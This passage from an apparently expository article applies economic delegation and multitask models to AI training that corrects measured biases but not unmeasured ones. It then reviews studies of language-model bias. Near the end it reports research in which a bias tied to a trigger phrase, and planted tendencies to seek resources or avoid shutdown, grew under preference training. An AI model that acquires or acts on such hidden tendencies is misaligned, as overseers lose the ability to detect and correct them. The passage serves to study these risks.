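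If she cares more about the first decision, the better of the two simple policies depends on how much more. At b = 0.3, the equal-decisions rule leaves her 0.018 worse off on the first decision and 0.036 better off on the second than separate menus do, so separate menus are better when the first decision matters more than twice as much as the second.

### When a different principal controls each decision

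The principal gains by accepting more error on one decision to reduce error on the other, which she can do only if she controls both. Often no one does, as in Koessler and Martimort's example of a utility commission that caps a regulated firm's prices while an environmental agency limits the firm's emissions.

In the first case, the agent deals with each principal in private, so each offers the menu she would offer if the other did not exist. With biases (0, 0.3), the first principal gives the agent complete freedom, the second caps her decision at 0.7, and the total loss is 0.054. The equal-decisions rule would lower the total but raise the first principal's loss from 0 to 0.018, so she has no reason to agree to it unless the second compensates her.

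Now suppose that the agent makes one public report and each principal has committed to a rule for responding to it. Koessler and Martimort's example has a bias of zero on one decision, which makes it the corrected case. When the example is translated into this setting, the first principal sets her decision equal to the report, the second sets hers 0.3 above the report but no higher than 0.7, and the agent tells the truth. The second principal can then do better by also setting her decision equal to the report. The agent responds by overstating θ by 0.15, up to a maximum report of 1, to balance its interests in the two decisions, and the second principal's loss falls from 0.054 to about 0.020. She has obtained something close to the equal-decisions rule on her own, but the first principal, whose agent was unbiased on her decision, now has the same loss instead of none.

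They proved that when both principals commit to rules based on a public report, such incentives to deviate always exist, so no pair of rules is stable. The proof covers only rules that vary continuously with the report and don't randomise.

Even without a public report, the corrected decision can be wrong if the agent cares about the gap between the two decisions. Koessler and Martimort add a term to the agent's loss that penalises departures from the gap it prefers. The principal who faces the larger bias still offers the same cap. Suppose the biases are (0, 0.3) and the agent gives this new term the same weight as each decision. In states above 0.4, the cap of 0.7 binds, and the agent also holds the first decision down to keep the gap closer to 0.3. In state 0.8, for example, it sets the first decision at 0.6. The first principal loses 0.018 on average across all states, although the agent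 shares her aim exactly and she has placed no restriction on it.

### Keeping the commitment

Like a one-decision cap, the equal-decisions rule works only if the principal lets the agent's choices stand. If she cannot commit to that, she gets only a coarse report on the shared fact. For biases (0, 0.3), her total loss is then 0.087, compared with 0.036 if she keeps to the rule and 0.054 with separate menus.

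A principal can get some of the benefit by committing on only one of the two decisions. In *Multi-dimensional communication with limited commitment*, Moroni studied a principal who can commit to how one decision will respond to the agent's report but makes the others as she thinks best after hearing it. In Moroni's model the decisions depend on separate facts. If the parties disagree strongly enough about the committed decision, the principal can get the agent to reveal everything relevant to the others, and the committed decision moves towards what she would choose with no information about it. An agent who cares strongly about that decision will tell the truth about the others in return for very small concessions on it.

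We can apply the same idea to one fact and an agent with biases (0, 0.3). Suppose the principal commits to setting the first decision 0.3 above whatever the agent reports, and promises nothing about the second. If she believes the report m, she will set the second decision at m. The agent's loss is then

(m + 0.3 − θ)² + (m − θ − 0.3)² = 2(m − θ)² + 0.18,

which is lowest when it reports the truth. She therefore has no reason to go back on the second decision, which is exactly right, and loses 0.09 on the first. A curved rule, in which the excess on the first decision starts at zero in the lowest state and builds up towards 0.3, cuts this to about 0.068. Rules like these suit a principal who can write enforceable rules only for the decision she can measure and cares more about the other.

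The principal has to distort the committed decision more here than in Moroni's theorem, because the agent has no bias on that decision and so responds only to a substantial change. An agent with a large bias there would respond to a slight one. In Moroni's setting, if training removed the agent's bias on the committed decision, the principal would therefore have to distort that decision more to learn the truth about the others.

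### The agent's interest in the corrected decision

The equal-decisions rule also depends on the agent caring about getting the first decision right. In the model, an agent with zero bias on the first decision wants the same first decision as the principal, and minds departures from it as much as departures from its own ideal second decision. Training might instead produce an agent that meets the target on the measured decision but gives that decision little weight when the two conflict.

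If the agent gives the first decision a weight of v relative to the second, it aims for θ + 0.3/(1 + v) under the equal-decisions rule. When v is 1, the excess over θ is the 0.15 found above. When v is 4, the excess is only 0.06, and with the best cap for that excess the principal's total loss is 0.007. When v is 0, the excess is the full 0.3, and the rule would make the first decision as bad as the second. Equal decisions beat separate menus as long as v is above about 0.6. An operator who knows only that the agent's past choices on the first decision were accurate can't infer v. To learn it, she would have to observe what the agent does when it can improve one decision only by worsening the other.

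### Biases in opposite directions

Koessler and Martimort assume that the agent is biased in the same direction on both decisions. If its biases are instead 0.3 and −0.3, they average to zero, so the agent chooses θ in every state under the equal-decisions rule and the principal loses nothing. The agent also reports θ exactly when it gives advice. The rule needs no cap, and the principal does not need to commit to it here, because she would not want to change the decisions after seeing them.

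Correcting the first bias leaves the agent with biases (0, −0.3), the mirror image of (0, 0.3). Requiring the two decisions to be equal, now with a floor of 0.15, gives a loss of 0.036, and the best menu gives about 0.029. Both decisions get worse, including the one on which the agent has become unbiased.

Whether the correction helps or hurts depends on how the principal was delegating before. If she had separate menus for the two decisions, with a cap on one and a floor on the other, she was losing 0.108. The correction cuts this to 0.054, or to 0.029 if she also starts to link the decisions. If she was already requiring equal decisions, she was losing nothing, so the correction could not help her. Developers who judge the agent on each decision separately would find large biases on both and have no reason to suspect that removing one could do harm.

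### The uniform distribution and the single fact

The figures for the best menu depend on the assumption that every state between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Koessler and Martimort say that parts of their solution would be intractable with any other distribution, and that other cases would probably need numerical methods. They are confident that full separation of the states would still hold in those cases, but they do not prove it.

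The simpler results depend less on the distribution. The agent's choice from the equal-decisions menu does not depend on how likely each state is. Without a cap, requiring equal decisions lowers the principal's loss by (b1 − b2)²/2 under any distribution, from 0.09 to 0.045 for biases (0, 0.3). The best cap does depend on the distribution, but choosing it is a one-decision problem with bias b̄, so Alonso and Matouschek's conditions for one decision also apply to the common decision. The argument for offering two slightly different pairs does not require uniformly distributed states either.

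The results rely much more heavily on both decisions depending on the same fact, and on the principal knowing this. The equal-decisions rule makes sense only because the two right answers are always equal. If θ1 and θ2 differed, the rule would force an agent that knew both to ignore the difference, and the loss could easily exceed the gain. *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) studies the opposite extreme, a principal who knows nothing about the joint distribution of the facts behind her decisions. When she guards against the worst case, she gains nothing from linking the decisions.

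## Delegating decisions that depend on separate facts

When each decision depends on its own fact, the principal has no reason to require equal decisions, but she can still link them by letting the agent choose a higher decision on one matter only if he accepts a lower one on the other. In this section the states are independent, the principal can commit to a menu, and nobody can make payments.

### Rationing claims

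Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, showed how much such trade-offs can achieve when there are many decisions. In their first example, two people vote between two options, and each person's gain from the second option over the first is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability. The two people's combined gain is highest when a strong preference beats a weak one. With a single vote, both would claim a strong preference, so the best workable rule is to flip a coin when they disagree. With two votes, the rules can require each person to claim a strong preference on exactly one, which gives each a reason to say truthfully which vote matters more to them.

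When there are many votes, each person must claim each of the four values on a quarter of them. Swapping a 1 and a 2 would only win the less important vote at the expense of the more important one, so people do best to be as truthful as the quota allows. The quota forces some lies, because true preferences rarely split into exact quarters, but the share of forced lies shrinks towards zero as the number of votes grows. Jackson and Sonnenschein proved this for any number of people and any finite set of options. In *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) found that the theorem holds once a bound in the original definition of approximate truthfulness is loosened.

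The theorem requires an ex ante Pareto efficient target, meaning that no other rule would make one of the people reporting better off on average without making another worse off. A principal's target of θ fails this test when she faces a single biased agent, who would always prefer θ + b. A quota can still work for her if the losses are squared and the biases are equal. She and the agent then disagree only about the sum of the decisions, as the discussion of advice showed. The quota fixes that sum by fixing which values the agent must assign, and the two agree on which matter should get which value.

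With n independent uniform states, the best quota gives the agent n evenly spaced decisions to assign, one to each matter. The agent's choice then amounts to a complete ranking, so the principal's loss per matter is 1/(6(n + 1)), as found earlier for rankings. If training then removes the bias on only some of the matters, the agent can exploit the same quota to favor the others. Suppose there are two matters, the quota consists of the decisions 1/3 and 2/3, and training changes the biases from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 0.5). The agent now assigns 2/3 to the second matter with probability 7/8, although the second state is the higher one with probability only 1/2.

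### Budgets

A quota restricts the agent more than necessary, since fixing the total is enough to remove the conflict. Suppose the principal requires n decisions to average 1/2 and leaves the rest to an agent with the same bias on each. The agent shifts every decision from its own ideal by the same amount, so each decision misses its state by the gap between 1/2 and the average state. The loss is 1/(12n) per decision and 1/12 in total, however large the bias. With five decisions, the total loss is 0.083, compared with 0.139 under the best quota.

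The loss per matter shrinks as n grows because the average of many independent states is almost certain to be close to 1/2. If one shock moved all the states together, a fixed average would prevent the agent from responding to it.

If training removes the bias on five matters out of ten, the principal can let the agent decide those five freely and require its decisions on the other five to average 1/2. By the same arithmetic, her loss on each uncorrected matter rises from 1/120 to 1/60, and her total loss stays at 1/12 until training removes the last bias.

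Frankel's *Delegating Multiple Decisions* (2016) extends the cap on a single decision to several decisions. When the agent's biases are constant, the best rule may be exactly a ceiling on a weighted average of the decisions. With two decisions, the agent can then choose any pair on one side of a straight line (a half-space). More generally, when there are many independent decisions, caps give the principal nearly the payoff she would get with perfect information. The paper's applications include capital investment, political delegation and the regulation of a monopolist's prices.

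The weights determine how the agent cuts its decisions to bring their weighted total down to the ceiling. With squared losses, it cuts each decision in proportion to its weight. If the weights are proportional to the biases, this removes the same fraction of every bias. Other weights remove a larger fraction of some biases than of others. Kleiner's *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) proves that, with constant biases and squared losses, a budget can be optimal only if its weights are proportional to the biases.

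Correcting only one bias changes which budget the principal should set. The right budget limits the sum of the decisions when the biases are (b, b), but it limits only the second decision when they are (0, b), because the weight on the first is then zero. A principal who keeps the old budget can do worse than if she ignored the agent. Suppose the states are uniform, the biases are (0.5, 0.5), and she requires the decisions to add up to 1. Her expected loss is 0.083. If training removes the first bias and she keeps the requirement, the agent takes 0.25 from the first decision and adds it to the second. Her expected loss rises to 0.208, compared with 0.167 if she ignored the agent and set both decisions at 1/2.

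An example with two standard normal states and biases (0.3, 0.4) shows the effect of updating the budget. The best menu caps 0.3a1 + 0.4a2 at about 0.82, and the principal loses 0.242 in total, compared with 0.66 when she asked the same agent for advice in two intervals. Once training has removed the first bias, the best menu caps the second decision at about 2.18. The total loss falls to 0.159, but the loss on the second decision rises slightly, from 0.155 to 0.159. The correction therefore hurts only a principal who gives the second matter more than about 20 times the weight of the first. Under the two-interval advice discussed earlier, a ratio of 1.5 was enough.

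### Which menus are possible

Besides a budget, a principal could offer a menu with separate caps, a curved boundary, a few isolated pairs, or options that include a gamble. Kleiner's main step is to describe all of these menus at once.

Let t = θ + b be the agent's ideal pair of decisions. An option with average decisions a and added variance s gives the agent a loss of

|a − t|² + s = |t|² − (2a·t − |a|² − s).

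The agent picks the option that maximizes the expression in brackets. The maximum value, V(t), measures how well the menu serves an agent with ideal t. If the agent could choose any option, V(t) would equal |t|².

For any single option, the bracket is a straight-line function of t. V is the highest of many such lines, so it is convex (it bends only upwards). It also can't exceed |t|², the payoff schedule for complete freedom, because a loss can't be negative. Kleiner proved that, conversely, any convex payoff schedule that never exceeds |t|² comes from some menu.

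To see why, take the flat surface that touches V at a given point. It has the form 2a·t − c. Since V is convex, the surface is never above V, and so never above |t|². Setting t = a shows that c is at least |a|². The surface therefore matches an option with average decisions a and variance c − |a|², and the menu consists of all such options. If the surface also touches |t|², the variance is zero and the option involves no gamble.

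The principal can now choose a schedule instead of a menu, and her expected loss turns out to be a simple function of it. Apart from terms she can't influence, it is the average of

b·(slope of V) − V.

The principal wants the agent to be well off, but she doesn't want its payoff to rise quickly in the direction of its bias, because that happens only when the agent makes decisions she considers too high.

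In the one-decision model with uniform states, the agent's ideals run from b to 1 + b, so the average slope of V is V(1 + b) − V(b). The principal's objective therefore puts a weight of 1 on V spread evenly over these ideals, an extra weight of b at the lowest ideal, and a weight of −b at the highest.

Kleiner's necessary and sufficient condition for optimality is that these weights balance. Within each group of states that lead to the same decision, it must be possible to cancel the negative weight by moving the positive weight outwards without changing its average position. Any weight left over must lie where the agent gets exactly its ideal. The cap at 1 − b meets this condition when b is below 1/2. Agents with ideals between 1 − b and 1 + b all take the cap, and they carry a positive weight of 2b. Moving half of it to each end cancels the −b at the top and leaves b at 1 − b, where the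 agent gets its ideal.

The test works because moving weight outwards never lowers the weighted total of a convex schedule. The balanced weights therefore give an upper bound on what any menu could achieve, and a menu that passes the test reaches that bound.

### Two uniform states, before and after the correction

With biases (b, b) and two uniform states, we can apply the test along lines parallel to the bias vector. On each line the difference θ1 − θ2 is constant and only the sum varies, so each line is a one-decision problem. When b is at least 1/2, the bias is so large relative to every line that the principal does best by fixing the sum of the decisions at the average sum of the states, which is always 1. These solutions combine into a single menu that fixes the sum at 1 and lets the agent choose the difference.

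Her loss is 1/24 on each decision. After training removes the first bias, the best menu lets the agent make the first decision freely and fixes the second at 1/2, so her losses are 0 on the first and 1/12 on the second. As with advice, the total stays at 1/12, but all of it now comes from the unmeasured decision. Being able to commit therefore doesn't reduce her loss when b is at least 1/2, before or after the correction.

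Whether the correction hurts her depends on the weights she puts on the two matters, as it did with advice. If b = 1/2 and she gives the second matter 1.5 times the weight of the first, the correction raises her loss from 0.104 to 0.125. When she cares much more about the second matter than the first, she can improve on both menus.

For b below 1/2, the best rules for the separate lines cannot be combined into one menu. The best rule for each line alone caps the higher decision at 1 − b. For example, with b = 0.1 and states 1 and 0.6, the principal would like the pair (0.9, 0.5) on that line. But an agent facing a cap of 0.9 on each decision would choose (0.9, 0.7), because its ideal second decision, 0.7, is below the cap. The best menu is a compromise with a curved boundary.

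The limits below come from solving the balance condition numerically for b = 0.1. When one decision is in the middle of its range, the other can go up to about 0.9, as it could under separate caps. An agent that wants both decisions high can raise them together only to about 0.83, so it has to show which one needs to be higher. If it holds one decision down to 0.1, it can raise the other to about 0.97.

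The table gives the principal's total loss. The third column is her loss under the best ceiling on the sum. The fourth is her loss if she knew the difference between the states, and no menu can give a smaller loss. The loss from the curved menu lies between this limit and the loss from the better of the two simple menus.

| Bias b | Biases (b, b), separate caps | Biases (b, b), ceiling on the sum | Biases (b, b), limit for any menu | Biases (0, b), best menu |
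|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0173 | 0.0182 | 0.0151 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.0587 | 0.0519 | 0.0437 | 0.0293 |
| 0.3 | 0.1080 | 0.0732 | 0.0684 | 0.0540 |
| 0.4 | 0.1493 | 0.0820 | 0.0811 | 0.0747 |
| 0.5 or more | 0.1667 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

After the correction, the best menu lets the agent make the first decision freely and caps the second at 1 − b. The correction reduces the total loss whenever b is below 1/2, but the reduction shrinks to zero as b approaches 1/2. The loss on the second decision rises. At b = 0.3, it goes from at most 0.037 to 0.054. At b = 0.4, a principal who gives the second decision 1.5 times the weight of the first is worse off after the correction.

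### Adding risk to the corrected decision

If the principal weights the two decisions equally, treating them separately is optimal for an agent with biases (0, b). But if she cares little about the decisions on which the agent agrees with her, every optimal mechanism adds risk to those decisions to discipline the agent on the others (Kleiner, Proposition 3).

Take uniform states and biases (0, 1/2). Without linking, the principal fixes the second decision at 1/2. Suppose she instead offers two options. In the first, the second decision is 1/4 and the agent makes the first decision freely. In the second, the second decision is 3/4, and after the agent has chosen the first decision, a coin flip moves it up or down by about 0.71, which gives it a variance of 1/2. The agent's losses from the two options are

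(θ2 + 1/4)² and (θ2 − 1/4)² + 1/2.

The agent is indifferent between the two options at θ2 = 1/2, so he takes the low option in lower states and the risky one in higher states. The principal learns which half of the range contains θ2, so her loss on the second decision falls from 1/12 to 1/48, a reduction of 1/16. The coin flip happens half the time and adds an average loss of 1/4 on the first decision. The menu benefits the principal if she gives the first decision less than a quarter of the weight of the second.

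Smaller gambles benefit the principal over a wider range of weights. If the options for the second decision are 0.45 and 0.55, the agent needs a variance of only 0.1 on the first decision to choose honestly, and the menu benefits the principal if the relative weight of the first decision is below 0.45. With uniform states and any b up to 1/2, some menu with risk beats the simple cap exactly when the principal gives the first decision less than half the weight of the second. For larger biases the threshold is 1/(1 + 2b), which is 1/3 at b = 1.

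A principal who cares very little about the first decision can remove the bias on the second altogether. She lets the agent choose any second decision a2 and adds a variance of 2b·a2 to the first. The agent's loss is then

(a2 − θ2 − b)² + 2b·a2,

which is lowest at a2 = θ2. The risk works like a tax on higher decisions. It costs her b on average on the first decision, so at b = 1/2 it beats fixing the second decision at 1/2 if the relative weight of the first is below 1/6.

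The penalty has to be random because the agent could undo a predictable one. If the rule set the first decision 0.7 above the agent's report, the agent would report 0.7 less, and the decision would still equal θ1. Before the correction, the agent wanted a higher first decision than the principal did, so she could instead make a high second decision unattractive by holding the first one down. After the correction, both want the first decision to equal θ1, so any penalty on it hurts them both.

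### Whether deliberate risk is practicable

An operator who tried this with a software agent would have to deliberately degrade the task that its developers had just fixed. The principal's weights may rule that out. If developers measured a task because errors on it are serious, the principal is unlikely to give it less than half the weight of the unmeasured one. The method suits a task that developers measured mainly because it was easy to measure.

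She would also have to go through with the gamble. Once the agent has chosen the risky option in the example, she knows that θ2 is above 1/2, and she would rather set the second decision at 3/4 and skip the coin flip. An agent that expects this will choose the risky option in every state. Having software run the flip automatically would solve the problem only if she could not override it. The range of possible decisions may also be too narrow. If the first decision has to stay between 0 and 1, no coin flip centred on the right answer can have a variance above 1/4, half of what the example needs.

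Like the equal-decisions rule, the gamble works only if the agent cares about getting the first decision right. If training rewarded a system for its proposal on the first task, whatever happened to the proposal afterwards, the system might be indifferent to a coin flip that spoils the result, and it would then always choose the higher second decision. If the agent gives errors on the first decision a quarter of the weight it gives errors on the second, the principal needs four times the variance to get the same behaviour, which makes her expected loss from the gamble four times as large. An operator could test whether the agent cares about the first decision by varying the risk and checking whether its choices on the second task change.

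Taking away discretion is easier to carry out than adding noise. With the same uniform states and biases (0, 1/2), suppose the agent may choose 0.45 for the second decision and keep its freedom on the first, or choose 0.55 and have the first decision fixed at 1/2. It takes the second option when θ2 is high, unless θ1 is far from 1/2. This menu beats separate treatment if the first decision has less than about 0.4 times the weight of the second. The menu involves no randomization, but one with a small gamble still beats separate treatment when the first decision has somewhat more weight. The principal must again commit to the menu, because once the agent has chosen 0.55, she would rather let it make the first decision.

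Limits on spending can have a similar effect without gambles. In *Delegating Resource Allocation* (2015), Galperti studied an agent that divides a finite resource among several categories and knows their benefits better than the principal does. The principal can set a floor or a cap for each category. Galperti found that the best policy can impose distorting limits on categories that cause no conflict of interest, because these limits curb the effect of the conflict elsewhere. Since the total is fixed, whatever the principal reserves for an uncontested category can't go to the one the agent favours. An operator who gives an agent a fixed amount of computing time or money could therefore set a minimum for the corrected task to limit what the agent spends on tasks where it is still biased.

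## How training on measured dimensions affects the unmeasured ones

Every comparison so far has assumed that training removes bias on the dimensions developers can measure and does not change it on the others. Economic work on incentives gives reasons to expect bias on the unmeasured dimensions to grow. In experiments on language models, some biases stayed the same after training, some grew, and some shrank along with the one developers targeted.

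### Three possible effects on the second bias

Suppose an agent has biases (b1, b2) on two decisions, and training brings b1 to zero. The second bias can stay at b2, move further from zero, or move closer to zero because the correction generalises to the second decision. It may also overshoot zero. If it goes from 0.1 to −0.1, the principal's losses are the same as if it had not moved, but she now needs a floor on the second decision instead of a cap.

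Training may also change how much the agent cares about each decision, which the model can represent by putting a weight on each squared gap. If only b1 changes, the earlier results still apply. The outcome on the second decision can get worse because b2 grows or because the decision's weight shrinks. A smaller weight does no harm when the decisions are separate, because the agent still picks the option nearest its ideal on each. When the decisions compete, a smaller weight acts like a larger bias. Suppose the agent would like to spend 0.6 on each of two tasks but has only 1 to spend. With equal weights, it spends 0.5 on each. If training makes it care four times as much about the first task as about the second, it spends 0.56 on the first and 0.44 on the second, although its ideal for the second is still 0.6.

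If the correction generalises, b2, the agent's bias on the unmeasured decision, shrinks. The weights the agent puts on the two decisions still matter to a principal who links them, because an agent that has stopped caring about the corrected decision will not accept a worse outcome on the other to protect it.

Moderate growth in the second bias does not cancel the benefit of correcting the first. Suppose the facts are independent and uniform, both biases start at 0.1, and the principal lets the agent make each decision under the best cap for that decision. Removing the first bias lowers her total loss from 0.017 to 0.009 if the second stays the same. She is worse off than at the start only if the second bias grows beyond about 0.147. If both biases start at 0.2, that threshold is 0.32. If both start at 1/4 or more, no amount of growth can raise her total loss above its starting level, because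 she can always make the second decision alone and lose 1/12, which is no more than she was losing on both decisions. These results depend on her noticing the growth and resetting the cap.

Removing an adviser's bias on one matter can worsen its advice on another unless the training generalises fairly strongly. An adviser with biases (0.3, 0.3) can report the exact difference between the two states, which leaves a loss of 0.042 on each. If training removes the first bias, the second must fall to about 0.144 or less for advice on the second matter to be as good as before.

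### Rewarding what one can measure

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) is the standard economic analysis of partly measurable work. In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can reward only the results she can measure. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and other things that tests do not capture. Holmström and Milgrom showed that an employer may do best to pay a fixed wage, even if she has a good measure of one task and the worker responds strongly to bonuses.

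*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) connects specifying AI reward functions to the principal–agent problem, citing Holmström and Milgrom. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) liken a reward function to a contract that does not cover every case, and argue that developers misspecify rewards unintentionally and unavoidably.

A small version of the multitask problem, worked out here for illustration, can produce all three effects. Suppose that without a bonus the agent puts one unit of effort into each of two tasks. Changing the first by x and the second by y costs the agent

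½x² + ½y² + kxy,

where k lies between −1 and 1. If k is positive, extra effort on one task makes effort on the other more costly. If the employer pays a bonus of w per unit of effort on the first task, the agent does best with

x = w/(1 − k²) and y = −kw/(1 − k²).

With a bonus of 0.3 and k = 0.5, effort on the measured task rises to 1.4 and effort on the unmeasured one falls to 0.8. With k = 0, effort on the unmeasured task stays at 1. With k = −0.5, effort on each task makes the other easier, and effort rises to 1.4 on the measured task and 1.2 on the unmeasured one.

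The best bonus also depends on k. If a unit of the first task is worth 1 to the employer, a unit of the second is worth β, and she ends up paying for the agent's effort through his salary, the bonus that maximises the total gain is 1 − βk. If k = 0.5 and the unmeasured task is worth twice as much as the measured one, the best bonus is zero. If k is negative, the bonus should be more than 1, the value of the measured task, because it improves the unmeasured task too.

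A bonus doesn't change a worker's tastes, so he goes back to his old division of effort when it ends. Training changes the system itself, and the finished system is no longer rewarded for its decisions. The multitask model therefore gives a reason for an unmeasured task to suffer during training, but whether the damage lasts depends on what the system has learned.

### A proxy that leaves something out

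*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a robot that optimises an incomplete goal. A human cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the robot's reward, called a proxy, covers only J < L of them. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, so beyond some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) proves in its first theorem that if the robot's optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower a missing attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

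Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers value the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. None of the four can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), in that order, for a total value of 16. If the designers reward only revenue and engagement, and the system takes equally from the other two, it first moves to (5, 5, 5, 5), where the value is 20, the highest possible. It then moves to about (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), where the value is 14.1. Designers who watched the total over only the first part of this path would conclude that rewarding just revenue and engagement worked.

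Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also determined when the value to the human falls without limit, whichever attributes the proxy includes. Roughly, this happens when moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and some attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough.

These proofs depend on the shared constraint. The robot gives no weight to diversity or well-being, so it lowers them to free resources for the attributes it does weight. If each attribute had its own supply of resources, the robot would gain nothing by lowering the ones it ignores. The result is therefore most relevant to agents that divide a fixed amount of money or computing time among tasks. A language model answering separate questions has no obvious budget of this kind, apart from the length of its answers.

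The robot's goal contains only the proxy, whereas the agents in the models of advice and delegation have an ideal for every decision, including the unmeasured ones. These agents accept worse results on some decisions to get closer to their ideal on others. Training on a measured task could produce either kind of system.

### A bias that outlasted training

Developers usually train language models on comparisons, in which people or other models pick the better of two answers. *Aligning to What?* (Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues, 2025) tested how this training affects racial bias that is not visible in the answers. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) had found that, among models already on the market, those trained on human feedback seemed to have the strongest hidden biases. Those models also differed in other ways that could explain the result, so Barnhart and colleagues trained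 models themselves and measured their hidden bias before and after.

They trained Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, to prefer helpful and harmless answers, using three methods. To measure covert bias, they showed the model tweets in African American English and versions of the same tweets in Standard American English, and compared how likely it was to describe each writer with words like those students had used in classic studies of ethnic stereotypes. To measure overt bias, they named the racial group instead.

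Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the compared answers without building a separate reward model, moved the average score for a personality trait by 0.18 in the covert test and 0.37 in the overt one. For the model Mistral 7B, the figures were 0.04 and 0.12. No method removed the pattern of covert associations, in which Llama 3 linked very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English and neutral ones with Standard American English. Training for longer, using other sets of comparisons, and translating the training text into African American English did not remove it either. Meta's instruction-trained version of Llama 3, which had far more training, came closer to treating all traits alike but linked nearly all of them more strongly with Standard American English.

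This is the best example here of an unmeasured bias that did not change, but it is not a clean partial correction. The comparisons rewarded harmlessness in general rather than the absence of overt racial bias. The overt bias moved without reaching zero, as every model in the overt test still linked African Americans, on average, with traits that people rate unfavourably. Barnhart and colleagues also updated only a small set of added parameters, and note that full training might have changed the biases more.

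### Correcting one social bias out of several

In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) came closer to the design the theory requires. They trained three models with DPO to remove gender bias only, then checked for bias on the other attributes in the same benchmark, including age, race, religion, disability and physical appearance. The questions are multiple choice. In one, parents choose between a preschool with a male teacher and another with a female teacher, and the model has to say who is a good teacher. Half of the questions include enough facts to answer, and for the rest the right answer is that one cannot tell.

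The table gives the average gain in accuracy over all attributes.

| Model | All questions | Too few facts to answer | Enough facts to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 14.5% | 2.8% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.6% | 3.7% | 11.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.7% | 2.9% | 5.5% |

Over all questions, accuracy rose on every attribute in every model, although the training data covered only gender. This is the strongest evidence here that a correction can generalise. But on questions with too few facts, accuracy fell on physical appearance in all three models, and on sexual orientation and disability in Llama. These declines do not show up in the averages over all questions.

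Some of Mistral's improvement came from learning the format of the test. Before training, it often failed to answer with a single letter as instructed, and training raised its share of valid answers by roughly 5 to 11% on most attributes. Llama and Qwen had almost always answered in the right form before training, so format cannot explain their gains. But the training and test questions came from the same benchmark and had the same structure, which Paraschou and colleagues say makes it hard to separate what the models learned about fairness from what they learned about the questions.

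A second study, *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025), found less generalisation and more damage. The team applied four methods to ten models, each time targeting one of four biases (gender, race, religion or profession). The score on the targeted bias improved in only 33 of 160 cases (20.6%), and the score on an untargeted bias got significantly worse in 31.5% of the checks.

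Two of the methods show how a correction can spill over. They take the list of numbers that represents the model's internal state, h, estimate a direction g along which it encodes gender, and subtract the part of h that lies along g. If the model encodes race along another direction r, and both directions have length 1, the reading for race changes from h·r to

h·r − (h·g)(g·r).

The last factor, g·r, measures how much the two directions overlap. If there is no overlap, the race reading stays the same. If the overlap is 0.5 and both readings are 0.3, removing the first cuts the second to 0.15. If the readings are 0.3 and −0.3, removing the first moves the second to −0.45. The same correction therefore shrinks the second bias when the two biases point the same way and enlarges it when they point in opposite directions. If these readings were biases on two separate decisions, the principal's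 loss on the second under its best limit would start at 0.054, then fall to 0.018 in the first case or rise to 0.081 in the second.

Chand and colleagues attribute their results to this kind of overlap, suggesting that models do not learn gender, race and religion as separate concepts, because the training text mixes them. Their evidence is less direct than their headline figures suggest. First, none of the four methods was full training. One only added instructions to the prompt, two altered the model's internal state as it ran, and one edited a few of its parameters. Second, the score combines fairness with coherence. A model with a coherence score of 90 that prefers the stereotype 60% of the time gets 72, and if its coherence falls to 80 at the same preference, it gets 64. A worse score on race can therefore mean a less fluent model rather than a more biased one. Third, the religion test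 had only 78 items, so one changed answer moves the measured preference by more than a percentage point.

### Training that strengthens an unmeasured bias

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, showed that an unmeasured bias can grow even if nobody rewards it and it competes with nothing, as long as it accompanies something that people do reward.

Researchers prepared Qwen2.5-7B so that when a request contained the words "can you", it gave either a good answer that mentioned AI or a poor one that did not, about equally often. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting pairs, the preferred answer mentioned AI and the rejected one did not, while the reverse was true in 0.1%. Human raters produced a similar split, 36% against 1.3%. When two answers had nearly the same content, GPT-4.1 usually preferred the one that did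 not mention AI, so its preference in the original pairs was for quality.

Training on these comparisons raised the share of answers that mentioned AI from 19% to 100%, with both DPO and a standard method that uses a separate reward model. The answers also got better, so a developer who measured only quality would have considered the training a success.

Selection alone can produce much of this effect. Suppose a fraction p of the model's answers carry the bias, and a developer draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If a biased answer always beats an unbiased one, the chance of keeping a biased answer is

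1 − (1 − p)^N.

Hahm and colleagues ran this procedure on a version of the model that linked quality and bias on every request, not only those with the trigger phrase. The table compares their results with the formula.

| Answers drawn | Biased, by the formula | Biased, observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4% | 45.4% |
| 2 | 70.2% | 65.0% |
| 4 | 91.1% | 81.6% |
| 8 | 99.2% | 93.6% |
| 16 | almost 100% | 97.2% |

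The observed figures are a little lower because the biased answer was not always selected. When Hahm and colleagues made biased answers only slightly better than the rest, selecting from 16 answers still raised the biased share from 11% to 33%. When they made the two kinds equally good, the share did not rise. The same selection procedure strengthened nine other planted biases, including sexism, praise for particular brands, and a tendency to seek resources or avoid being shut down.

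Keyword use also increased under four independent reward models that slightly disfavoured the keyword, because they too preferred the better answers. Two methods designed to make reward models ignore irrelevant features slowed this increase, but the answers improved much less.

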